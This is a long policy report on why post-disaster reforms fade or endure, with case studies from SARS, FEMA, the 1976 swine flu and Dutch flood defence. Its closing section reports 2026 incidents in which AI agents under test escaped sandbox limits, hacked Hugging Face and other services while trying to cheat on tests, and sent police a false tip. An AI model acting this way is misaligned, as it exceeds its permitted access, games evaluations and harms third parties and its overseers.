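Recessions can end a programme much faster, because supplies that nobody has used are hard to defend in a fiscal crisis. In 2006 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, announced that the state would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on medical supplies and mobile hospitals for earthquakes, fires and pandemics. According to press reports that Harford cites, the stockpile was to include 50 million N95 respirators, 2,400 portable ventilators and equipment for 21,000 extra beds. After the 2008 recession, his successor, Jerry Brown, cut the funding, and by April 2020 the stockpile could not be found.

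### How much would be left after seventeen years?

As an illustration, suppose a country finishes its reforms after SARS with all the capacity it needs to detect and contain an epidemic, and that this capacity then decays continuously at an assumed rate of 10 percent a year. The share left after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*), so about 18 percent would be left after the 17 years between SARS and COVID-19.

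If the country held a full exercise every three years, and each one restored all the lost capacity, capacity would never fall below about 74 percent, its level just before each exercise. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of decay.

| Decay per year | Left after 17 years without exercises | Lowest level with a full exercise every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 91% |
| 6% | 36% | 84% |
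| 10% | 18% | 74% |
| 20% | 3% | 55% |

How quickly preparedness fades is very uncertain. The health grants lost 3 to 5 percent of their value each year, while Thompson's estimates for production knowledge would leave almost none of it after 17 years.

Exercises rarely restore all the capacity that has been lost. If each one recovered only half of the loss, the lowest level at 10 percent decay would settle at about 59 percent. An exercise may also change nothing. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, and Ian Boyd, a former senior scientific adviser to the government, later wrote that officials had learned what would help but "did not necessarily implement those lessons". Real emergencies can also restore capacity. Taiwan's command centre never went more than about five years without one, so if each emergency restored its capacity fully, as the illustration generously assumes, that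 capacity would not have fallen below about 61 percent.

The model also treats capacity as one quantity, although its parts decay in different ways. Masks expire on a known date, while a law can stay in force for decades. A testing laboratory with only 18 percent of its staff left may be unable to run any tests. Decay can be uneven, as in Madsen's mines, where protection held for two years and then disappeared over the next three. The model also doesn't account for whether the old capacity suits the new threat, which was Singapore's problem in the dormitories.

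### When letting go makes sense

Readiness costs money every year, and most alarms don't recur in the same form. SARS never returned as an epidemic. If a laboratory costs $20 million a year to keep ready and a country has a 2 percent chance of needing it each year, the laboratory is worth keeping only if it would prevent more than $1 billion of harm when used. As with the bank rules, a later cut in preparedness may only correct an earlier overreaction.

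Coal mining provides some evidence that caution after a disaster can be too expensive. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied what happened after a mine accident killed five or more people. In the second year afterwards, other mines in the same state had an 80 percent lower rate of deaths and an 18 percent lower rate of less serious accidents, but they also produced 11 percent less coal per hour worked. Using $6.5 million for each life saved, the researchers valued the extra safety at $1.93 per hour worked and the lost output at $4.84. On these numbers, mines were right to relax somewhat, because the extra safety would have been worth its cost only if a life were valued at nearly $18 million.

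The same argument works less well for flood insurance. Most homeowners pay 30 to 40 percent more than the expected damage to their homes, so going without insurance can be reasonable. But Gallagher assumes that the risk of flooding stayed the same, and prices hardly changed. A household that bought a policy after a flood and dropped it a few years later was probably wrong either to buy it or to drop it, unless its own circumstances had changed.

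Letting preparedness decline is much harder to defend where there was little of it to begin with. American mines already operated under strict rules, so making them safer was expensive, whereas federal spending on preparing for natural disasters was barely 1 percent of the damage they did. The type of preparation matters too. Harford finds it understandable that countries had too few spare doctors and hospital beds for a pandemic, because these are expensive, but finds it much less clear why they had so few masks.

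## When do institutions learn the wrong lesson?

A government can fund and staff a reform for decades and still be badly prepared because it drew the wrong lesson from the disaster that prompted the reform. It may blame the wrong cause, or understand the last disaster correctly but treat a different threat as if it were the same. Its remedy may also work as intended but create a new danger.

### Blaming the wrong cause: FEMA after 9/11

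Birkland argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 revealed few flaws in American emergency management. He attributes the failure to stop the hijackers to problems such as poor intelligence, poor military planning and weak immigration controls. Once the planes had hit, local services responded reasonably well for a disaster of that size. The Arlington County fire department took command at the Pentagon. New York had to abandon its emergency operations centre beside the twin towers, but soon set up another at the police academy and then on a pier. The response did have specific weaknesses. For example, communications failed, and the police and fire departments did not share a command.

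After the September 11 attacks, Congress moved FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security and gave its preparedness work to a different part of the department. The FBI and the CIA, which had more to do with the failure to prevent the attacks, stayed outside. Birkland attributes this partly to politics, since FEMA was too weak to rally supporters against the move. The new system was based on the assumption that local responses to the attacks had been poor and that the federal government should therefore direct them. Local agencies used federal grants to buy equipment for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, but the money was spread so evenly that some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington had too little. Birkland writes that priorities changed so fast that nobody could make progress in arguing for a new programme like Project Impact.

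Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, months after the government adopted a new National Response Plan. Birkland considers the confused response a predictable result of these changes. He argues convincingly that the attacks did not justify moving FEMA. It is less clear that the move caused the failures in New Orleans, since FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks.

In 2006 Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which returned preparedness work to FEMA and required the agency's head to have experience in emergency management, but left FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security. The changes seem to have helped. FEMA sent staff and supplies ahead of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and did much better than in 2005, but it ran badly short of staff and supplies after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017. In 2025 the Trump administration got around the experience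 requirement by using acting heads with little background in disaster work.

The administration also replaced the response plan after Katrina. According to Birkland, federal officials tried to write the new one with almost no help from state and local emergency managers. They took the failure of a centralised plan as a reason for more central planning.

### Misapplying a correct lesson: swine flu in 1976

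In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. Most had the usual strain, but laboratories found a swine flu virus in a soldier who had died and in several others. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what the government did next.

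Officials had studied the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and drawn a sensible lesson. Both times a new strain had spread around the world, and most Americans had got the vaccine too late or not at all. This time the government had months to prepare. But by early March, searches in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad had found no further spread between people.

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met to advise the Center for Disease Control. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they didn't tell one another their figures. The chance that a pandemic would be as deadly as 1918 was a separate question. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if both chances were 2 percent, the combined chance was 1 in 2,500. Even if both were 20 percent, it was only 4 percent.

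These odds dropped out of the advice as it moved up the government. David Sencer, the Center's director, wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that projections showed the virus would kill one million Americans that year.

One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. President Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Officials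 suspended them on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. The pandemic never came, and later research estimated roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases.

Making the vaccine in spring was still a reasonable decision, despite that outcome. A 5 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people is an expected loss of 5,000 lives, far more than the harm from side effects. But by October nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere for eight months, so a pandemic had become much less likely. Sencer had tied the decision to manufacture, which was urgent, to the decision to vaccinate, which wasn't, and the government hadn't agreed on what would justify changing course.

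The memory of 1976 could also have misled officials when another swine flu appeared in 2009. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) compared the two outbreaks that June and asked whether the government would repeat its mistakes. An official who had concluded from 1976 that swine flu alarms are false would have been wrong, because the new virus spread around the world. But it was mild for most people, and some complained that health authorities had overreacted. Two Canadian doctors quoted in the Australian magazine Inside Story blamed WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans".

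### Creating a new danger: the locked cockpit door

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Half a minute later his co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The co-pilot ignored the air traffic controllers and kept the door locked while people outside called, knocked and finally tried to break in. After ten minutes the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

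After the 2001 attacks, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry. The *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French accident investigator, finds that the regulators had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit. They later adjusted the rules to allow for sudden loss of cabin pressure and pilots who fell ill, but never fully considered a pilot who meant to crash.

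There was some reason to consider the danger of a pilot alone in the cockpit. In 1999 a relief co-pilot who was alone at the controls of an EgyptAir airliner put it into a dive, for reasons investigators could not establish. The captain got back in and tried to regain control, but the plane crashed, killing 217 people. With the reinforced doors fitted after the September 11 attacks, he might not have got in at all. In November 2013 a Mozambican pilot crashed his airliner in Namibia after the first officer had left the cockpit, killing 33 people. 50SkyShades' *Germanwings crash have cockpit doors changed* notes that this crash did not lead to the immediate policy changes that followed the Germanwings crash.

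The doors can also help protect a flight from a dangerous pilot. In 2012 a JetBlue captain began to rave during a flight to Las Vegas and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer let in an off-duty captain, passengers restrained the sick man when he tried to get back in, and the plane landed safely.

BEA considered several new cockpit door designs, including fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot who leaves, and a door behind the toilet so pilots would not have to enter the cabin. It recommended none of them, because they either weakened protection against attackers or added cost for little gain in security. Its eleven recommendations concern pilots' mental health, their loss of income if doctors declare them unfit, and when doctors may break confidentiality. The investigators thought the co-pilot had probably hidden his illness because he feared losing his career. The doors may well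 have saved more lives than the 150 lost in the crash, though nobody can count the hijackings they prevented.

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought a second person might deter a suicidal pilot or open the door, but it listed crashes in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994 that pilots caused with a colleague beside them. Letting cabin crew into the cockpit could also create a new security risk. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that BEA did not recommend making the rule compulsory. German airlines adopted the rule within days and dropped it in 2017.

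### Why wrong lessons are convincing

Large disasters are so rare that an institution often has only one to learn from. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, examined how organisations interpret such events. An organisation needs its members to agree on what happened and to be right about it, but agreement is often easier to reach. The flu committee of 1976 agreed partly because its members never compared their estimates of the odds of a pandemic.

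Institutions can also learn the wrong lesson because a single disaster fits many explanations. The response to Katrina may have failed because of the reorganisation, poor appointments, mistakes in New Orleans or the size of the storm, and one hurricane isn't enough to tell how much each mattered. A few cases are not much better evidence. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, wrote in February 1976 that flu epidemics had come exactly eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that the country should prepare for another around 1979. His prediction rested on two intervals. An old strain returned in 1977 and caused a mild pandemic, but the next pandemic caused by a new strain came in 2009.

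When leaders have few cases to learn from, they often rely on an analogy. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that they tend to draw on the last big event in their country's history or on what they lived through as young adults, and pay more attention to what happened than to why. The historian Ernest May had taken a similar view of American foreign policy in 1973, when he thought officials usually seized on the first parallel that came to mind. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) lists leaders who invoked the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler. Harry Truman did so over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam, although their opponents had little in common.

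A politician may choose the analogy after choosing the policy. Yuen Foong Khong tested this in *Analogies at War* (1992), using records of how Johnson's advisers argued in private. He concluded that the comparisons had shaped their thinking. The Korean War made the advisers want to defend South Vietnam, but it also made them afraid that China would intervene again, which helps explain why they chose to bomb the north gradually.

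*Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), a study of small countries' alliances, proposes that governments learn mainly from events as large as world wars and depressions, and that they draw simple lessons about which policies succeed or fail. These countries tended to keep a policy that had served them in the last world war and abandon one that had failed. This is a crude way to learn, because a good decision can turn out badly. People in Washington remembered the swine flu programme as a fiasco, though many of them would presumably have praised the same decision if the virus had spread. Lebow and Zhang (2024) observe in *History, Learning, and International Relations* that researchers know less about why some lessons catch on and others don't.

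Inquiries could correct these mistakes, but the public and politicians often want them to assign blame or to show that things are under control. Plans can also be used to reassure people. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke describes how planners make an unmanageable disaster look manageable by comparing it with a smaller one that they have dealt with. He calls the resulting plans "fantasy documents". American civil defence planners, for example, used peacetime evacuations to argue that cities could be emptied before a nuclear war. The oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound was another fantasy document. It promised to recover much of the oil, but after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, crews recovered roughly a tenth. Even honest planners can write such documents, because they often believe them.

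### Is it a mistake to prepare for the last disaster?

Britain planned for an influenza pandemic but faced a coronavirus, and bank rules written after 2008 did too little to address interest rate risk. Such examples are easy to find afterwards, because any plan specific enough to be useful won't fit most possible future disasters. Successful preparation for a similar disaster gets less attention because little goes wrong.

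Preparing for a specific threat has often worked when the next one was similar, as with South Korea's COVID-19 tests after MERS and flood protection on the Danube after the 2002 floods.

A government choosing between specific and general preparation should therefore ask how likely a repeat is. Suppose a specific plan prevents 60 percent of the damage if the next disaster is like the last one and 10 percent if it isn't, while a general plan prevents 30 percent either way. The specific plan is better whenever the chance of a repeat is above 40 percent. Few governments could estimate that chance well, but they can usually tell that another flood on the same river is more likely than another epidemic of the same virus.

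It is fairer to judge a plan by what its makers knew at the time. Officials knew that hurricanes threatened New Orleans, so they had no good excuse for giving natural disasters less attention after 2001. Alexander asked his question in 1976, before the government had committed itself. The cockpit door regulators have a better defence, because pilots rarely crash on purpose. 50SkyShades cites a database with 14 such incidents involving commercial aircraft.

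### Remedies and the evidence for them

Neustadt and Fineberg's closing chapter, *Reflections*, proposes several changes to how officials make such decisions. Officials should separate urgent choices from those that can wait, and publish their assumptions. If experts refuse to give probabilities, officials should ask a broader version of Alexander's question: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? Scientists from outside the field should check the reasoning. People who have run clinics and state health departments should look for practical problems, because the planners of 1976 had not thought enough about children's doses or the manufacturers' legal liability. The government could also have made the vaccine and promised to start vaccinating only after a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics in the states claimed that they could then have vaccinated people within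 two months.

That claim is untested, and two months might have been too slow for a fast pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg admit they write in "the hopeful light of hindsight". They also found that officials were slow to adopt their approach. When a federal flu panel met in January 1978, it had a list of specific questions, but nobody made its members answer them one by one.

Another remedy is the "red team" of outsiders that Britain's Covid inquiry recommended. There is little evidence that red teams help in disaster planning. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that people think more carefully when someone really disagrees with them than when someone has been told to play devil's advocate. But the 1976 committee had a real dissenter, Alexander, whom the others found easy to discount because he was mild and had a reputation for caution. Sencer did not draw him out. A red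 team probably needs a chair who has to respond to its objections.

Organisations can learn from disasters that haven't happened by considering varied scenarios. March and colleagues recommend studying near misses and imagining how events could have gone differently, which gives an organisation more than one case to think about. Britain has agreed to plan for a wider range of scenarios, but it is too early to say whether this will improve its response to a real disaster.

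The best-supported remedy is probably to maintain abilities that are useful in many kinds of disaster. Birkland notes that warning systems, evacuation plans and training for emergency crews differ little between terrorist attacks and natural disasters, so local managers could adapt them with minor changes. New York's improvised command centre in 2001 and Taiwan's epidemic command centre are examples of such abilities. These are only individual cases, though, and capable governments may be better at everything. Calling a system "all hazards" also doesn't ensure that it suits every disaster. After 2001, the Department of Homeland Security took a system designed around terrorism and applied it to hurricanes. Even a general command centre needs tests, vaccines or boats that suit the particular emergency, and somebody has to pay for those before knowing which emergency it will be.

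## What do the reforms that lasted have in common?

A few reforms have survived for decades, through changes of government and long periods when nothing went wrong. The Netherlands still maintains the flood defences it strengthened after 1953. Florida still has the strict building code it wrote after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and the United States has insured bank deposits since the Great Depression. Each reform costs money even in quiet years, and each has a different way of making sure that someone keeps paying.

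### Dutch flood defence since 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953 a North Sea storm broke the dykes in the south-west of the Netherlands, and 1,836 people died. The government appointed a commission of engineers within three weeks and spent the next four decades closing most of the south-western estuaries with dams and storm barriers. The commission also proposed that each dyke should withstand a water level defined by how rarely it was expected to occur. Around Amsterdam and Rotterdam this was once in 10,000 years. Later standards were once in 1,250 years along most of the big rivers and once in 250 on the upper Meuse. The chance of such a level occurring within fifty years is about 0.5 percent under the first standard, 4 percent under the second and 18 percent under the third.

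The Dutch parliament wrote the flood-defence standards into law in 1996, after high water on the rivers in 1993 and again in 1995, when officials evacuated about 250,000 people. The law also required regular checks of every major defence, at first every five years and now every twelve. According to *Assessing safety*, a page by HHNK, the water authority north of Amsterdam, the authority sends the results to the minister, reports to an inspectorate every year, and reinforces any defence that falls short. A minister who wants to save money therefore has to lower the standard openly or explain why a dyke doesn't meet it.

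Funding for Dutch flood defences is also partly protected. Regional water authorities, which raise their own taxes, manage about 90 percent of the 3,800 kilometres of main defences, according to Engineers Ireland's *Should Ireland go Dutch for flood protection policies and measures*. A national Delta Fund pays for upkeep and upgrades, and a Delta Commissioner must propose measures every year, according to the government's Delta Programme. Rotterdam's storm barrier closes every September as a test, and in December 2023 it closed automatically against a storm surge.

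Although it had not had another disaster on the scale of 1953, the Netherlands replaced its flood standards in 2017 with new ones that are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage. But the Delta Programme aims to have all the main defences meet them only by 2050, so the law allows long delays. In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that the country must double its annual water spending to guarantee basic flood safety, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*. Official policy also calls for safer land use and better crisis plans, but the Netherlands Court of Audit (2023) found that in practice the result was nearly always stronger dykes. Officials quickly rejected changes to land use and did not consider crisis measures.

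### Florida's building code

Miami-Dade County had already adopted a strict building code in 1957, after several hurricanes, and neighbouring Broward County soon followed. South Florida then went 27 years without a severe hurricane until Andrew, and builders put up hundreds of thousands of homes. *The Case for Preserving Florida's Building Code System* (2017), a paper by FLASH, a coalition that campaigns for strong codes, cites research which found that subdivisions from the late 1960s came through Andrew best, while much newer ones did badly. The researchers partly blamed the gradual weakening of the code between severe hurricanes.

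After Andrew, a state commission found that over 400 local jurisdictions and state agencies were developing and enforcing building codes inconsistently. The legislature replaced the local codes with a single state code, which took effect in March 2002. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done 2018) estimates from ten years of insurance data that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72 percent. The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions* describes an earlier version of the study, which used 593,663 claims and wind records for 18 storms between 2001 and 2010. Homes built after 2000 lost 47 to 72 percent less than older ones. Newer houses have newer roofs, which would help them under any code, but being new had not protected houses from Andrew.

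The code added about $3,254 to the price of an average new house. The savings per dollar spent are less certain. Estimates range from $2.37 in the earlier version's fifty-year projection to $6 in the published article, and the data include the exceptionally destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Still, the code pays for itself even on the lowest estimate.

State law requires a new edition of the Florida Building Code every three years. The Florida Building Commission, which writes the code, has seats for contractors, engineers, insurers and manufacturers. It has approved nearly 196,000 building products for use across the state, according to its executive director's *Annual Report FY 2024* (Burke, 2025). Manufacturers would lose those statewide approvals if every county went back to its own rules. The commission also pays for hurricane research, and a damage survey it ordered after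 the storms of 2024 again found that houses built to the code did better.

Until 2017, each new edition of the international model codes automatically became the base of Florida's building code. Home builders said this made houses needlessly expensive, and that year they won a change that lets the Florida Building Commission pick the model-code changes it thinks the state needs. Carrier Management (2018), an insurance trade publication, reports that insurers, architects, engineers and firefighters campaigned against the change, and that the state's estate agents also opposed it. The proposal failed in committee, but its supporters attached it to another bill at the end of the session. For the edition due on 31 December 2026, the commission considered 1,500 changes and approved 658.

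The damage so far seems small. The 2017 law kept the three-year cycle and the model codes as the starting point (International Code Council, *Florida legislature updates code adoption procedures*, 2017). IBHS, which insurers fund, gave Florida 95 points in *Virginia edges Florida for first, Louisiana climbs three spots, Mississippi most improved* (2024), the same as in 2021.

In 2025, after three hurricanes, Florida's legislature almost unanimously passed a law that sped up rebuilding but also stopped cities and counties from tightening their own rules for at least two years, according to the Miami radio station WLRN (2025). About two dozen local governments sued. In January 2026 a state Senate committee voted 8–0 to end much of the freeze early, according to WGCU's *Senators back revising growth law that's been roundly criticized* (2026). The legislature has therefore protected the state's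 minimum standard better than the freedom of towns to exceed it.

### Deposit insurance since 1933

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and their customers lost $1.3 billion, according to Living New Deal's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) (1933)*. Congress created the FDIC in 1933 to guarantee small deposits. The limit was $2,500 per person at first and is now $250,000. Customers who trust the guarantee have no reason to join a run, so the guarantee prevents some of the bank failures that the FDIC would otherwise have to pay for. The FDIC says that no depositor has lost insured money since the guarantee began in January 1934.

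The FDIC's insurance fund gets its money from premiums that banks pay and from interest on government bonds, so it doesn't compete with schools or defence in the annual budget. Many bankers had fought the idea, but an FDIC history says most of the original opponents had apparently changed their minds within about two years because bank failures had fallen so far. By 1948 the FDIC had repaid the government's start-up money, and only 404 insured banks had closed, according to a Time report. Before 1933, more than 500 banks a year had failed even in good times.

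The federal guarantee of bank deposits has survived two severe tests, but the fund behind it ran out of money both times. In the 1980s the FDIC boasted that it had maintained public confidence without spending a penny of taxpayers' money. By 1991 the fund was insolvent. Congress let it borrow more from the Treasury, set a minimum size for it and told regulators to step in earlier at weak banks. The fund's balance fell below zero again in 2009, and banks refilled it by paying three years of premiums in advance. A separate fund for savings and loan associations collapsed in the 1980s, and the crisis in that industry cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Insurance had contributed to the losses, because insured depositors had no reason to avoid reckless institutions.

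### Patashnik's explanation

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six areas of American policy, including airline regulation, farm subsidies and taxes, after Congress passed major reforms. He concludes that the reforms that last destroy the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and create a new one. People and companies then invest on the assumption that the new rules will stay, new organisations form around those rules, and groups that can fight back would lose money if the reform were repealed.

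Airline deregulation is one reform that lasted. After 1978 airlines could choose their own routes and fares, and Congress closed the agency that had controlled them. Airlines built networks around hub airports, and new low-cost carriers appeared that could not have existed before. By the 1990s a return to the old system would have hurt most of the industry, and no agency was left to run it. By contrast, the tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates but left the same congressional committees in charge. Few people had organised their affairs around the simpler code, and Congress gradually added breaks back.

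In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) stresses that Patashnik chose reforms that benefit the general public and lack powerful backers, which makes them similar to disaster preparedness. But none of Patashnik's six areas concerns disasters, and Kelman was a sympathetic reviewer because he had led one of the book's reforms as an official. Patashnik has also qualified the theory. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, which discusses Dodd-Frank, he and Zelizer argue that a reform's power to create its own supporters depends on circumstances and that opponents can contest it.

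Deposit insurance fits the theory well, because nearly every household with a bank account benefits from it. Florida's reform also fits, because the state abolished the patchwork of local building codes. The Dutch reform involved huge investments but kept the old arrangement. Regional water authorities, which date from the Middle Ages, still do the work and raise the taxes, although mergers have cut their number from roughly 2,500 in 1950 to 21.

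### Six features and ten reforms

The three reforms and Patashnik's theory suggest six features that might help a reform last:

- It exists in physical things or contracts, which stay in place when attention fades.
- It has its own revenue, so nobody has to vote for it every year.
- The law fixes dates for reviewing it.
- People rehearse it, which slows the loss of skills.
- An organised group would lose by its repeal.
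- The hazard comes back often enough to remind people why they have it.

The table applies these features to the three reforms and to seven from the SARS, 9/11, 2008 and COVID-19 cases.

| Reform and outcome | Things or contracts | Own revenue | Review dates in law | Rehearsal | Constituency | Frequent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood defence (held) | Yes, dykes and barriers | Yes, water authority taxes | Yes, every 12 years | Yes, yearly barrier test | Yes, most of the population | Partly, high water but few floods |
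| Florida code (held) | Yes, the houses | Partly, surcharge on permits | Yes, every 3 years | Partly, surveys after storms | Yes, insurers and engineers | Yes, hurricanes |
| Deposit insurance (held) | Yes, guaranteed accounts | Yes, bank premiums | Partly, yearly target for the fund | Partly, practice on small failures | Yes, depositors | Yes, banks fail most years |
| SARS: Taiwan's epidemic command (held) | Partly, designated hospitals | No, state budget | No, only multi-year plans | Partly, real outbreaks instead | Partly, a public that remembered | Yes, three outbreaks by 2015 |
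| SARS: Canada's health agency (decayed) | No, mostly staff and plans | No, annual budget | Partly, yearly health report | Partly, too few exercises | No, no organised group | Partly, influenza in 2009 |
| 9/11: TSA (held) | Yes, checkpoints | Partly, ticket fee that Congress diverts | No, permanent law without reviews | Yes, covert tests | Yes, unionised officers | No, few attempts |
| 9/11: intelligence director (shrunk) | No, coordination only | No, annual budget | No, permanent law without reviews | Partly, daily briefings | No, voters rarely notice it | Partly, smaller plots |
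| 2008: bank capital rules (mostly held) | Yes, capital already raised | Yes, the Fed's earnings | Yes, yearly stress tests | Yes, the same tests | No, banks lobby against them | Partly, 2020 and 2023 |
| 2008: consumer bureau (shrunk) | No, rules and staff | Yes, the Fed's earnings | Yes, rules reviewed after 5 years | Partly, daily complaints | No, scattered borrowers | Yes, constant disputes |
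| COVID-19: Britain's reforms (too early) | Partly, Moderna's plant | No, departmental budgets | No, yearly statement only promised | Partly, one exercise | Partly, bereaved families | No, pandemics are rare |

If a "yes" counts as one and a "partly" as a half, the three oldest reforms score between 5 and 5.5, while Canada's agency scores 1.5 and the intelligence director's office 1. Hindsight may have widened this encouraging gap, because anyone filling in such a table already knows how the cases ended and can easily give a survivor a generous "partly".

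### Where the list fails

The TSA and the consumer bureau both score 3.5, but only the TSA lasted. Taiwan's epidemic command lasted with a score of 2.5. The consumer bureau had its own revenue, but this did not protect it once its acting director stopped requesting the money.

The six features don't include who can end a reform, which may matter more than some of them. One appointee can empty an office in Washington, whereas Dutch flood defence depends on 21 separate authorities, and a depositor at a failed bank has a legal claim to the money whatever the head of the FDIC thinks. But this explanation is drawn from the same few cases as the six features.

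Frequent exposure is not enough either. Mississippi's legislature blocked a strong statewide building code after Hurricane Katrina, and the code it adopted in 2014 lets towns opt out, according to Scientific American. Texas still had no mandatory statewide code when Hurricane Harvey damaged or destroyed 200,000 homes there in 2017. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, told Carrier Management that states can get away with weak houses "because somebody's always bailing them out". In 2016 FEMA proposed less generous aid for states that failed to prepare, but the states lobbied against the proposal and the administration dropped it. If Fugate is right, states learn less from a disaster when someone else pays for the damage. The Dutch, by contrast, have kept up their sea defences for seventy years without another flood like that of 1953.

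Review dates don't help if a missed deadline ends the reform, as it did with Section 702. The Dutch standards, by contrast, stay in force after each assessment. A reform can also have constituencies on both sides. Florida's insurers and engineers were well organised, but the home builders still beat them in 2017.

### Survivors and useful reforms

This report includes the three oldest reforms because they lasted, so they can't show how many reforms with the same features disappeared. A reform can also seem lasting and later fail. In 1985, seven years before Hurricane Andrew, South Florida's first building code would have been an obvious choice for a list of lasting reforms. It was nearly thirty years old, the law required builders to follow it, and many people considered it the strongest hurricane code in the country.

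Buildings, staff and supporters may also be a result of a reform's survival rather than its cause, since a reform that survives for other reasons has time to acquire them. A fair test would score reforms on these features when governments adopt them, then follow the failures as well as the successes. The three reforms also address hazards that return in much the same form, so they had an easier task than an epidemic agency.

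Patashnik's mechanism can protect bad policies as well as good ones. American flood insurance charged some owners of risky houses much less than their expected losses. Congress voted in 2012 to reduce these subsidies, but delayed the change in 2014 after the owners protested. The Cato Institute, which generally favours smaller government, describes the concern that subsidised insurance encourages people to take more risk.

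The same programme makes communities adopt minimum building standards on flood plains, which seem to work. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) compared places on either side of the regulatory boundary in Florida and estimated that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60 percent. About a quarter of the reduction came from people building elsewhere.

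## What have the AI incidents of 2026 changed so far?

The responses to the AI incidents of 2026 are at most a few months old, so most can be judged so far on only one of the four tests, whether anyone adopted them. They range from precautions that companies can drop at any time to laws with deadlines, and several began before the incidents.

### The incidents and the harm they did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. Most already had an answer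 that would have counted, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

Other incidents came to light later. In June an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. By late October OpenAI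 had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The known harm from the AI incidents is small compared with the other disasters. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents the leading companies have reported caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". The breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, because the public and legislators learned on the same day, 21 July, that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

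### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped the tests when it traced the attack to its own agents. It then paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI would therefore probably have slowed down somewhat for Astra even without the breach, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

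The tightened security failed about a month after OpenAI announced it. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

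OpenAI's training pauses had all ended by 1 October. OpenAI had presented them as time to fix particular weaknesses, so their ending is neither decay nor rollback. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed.

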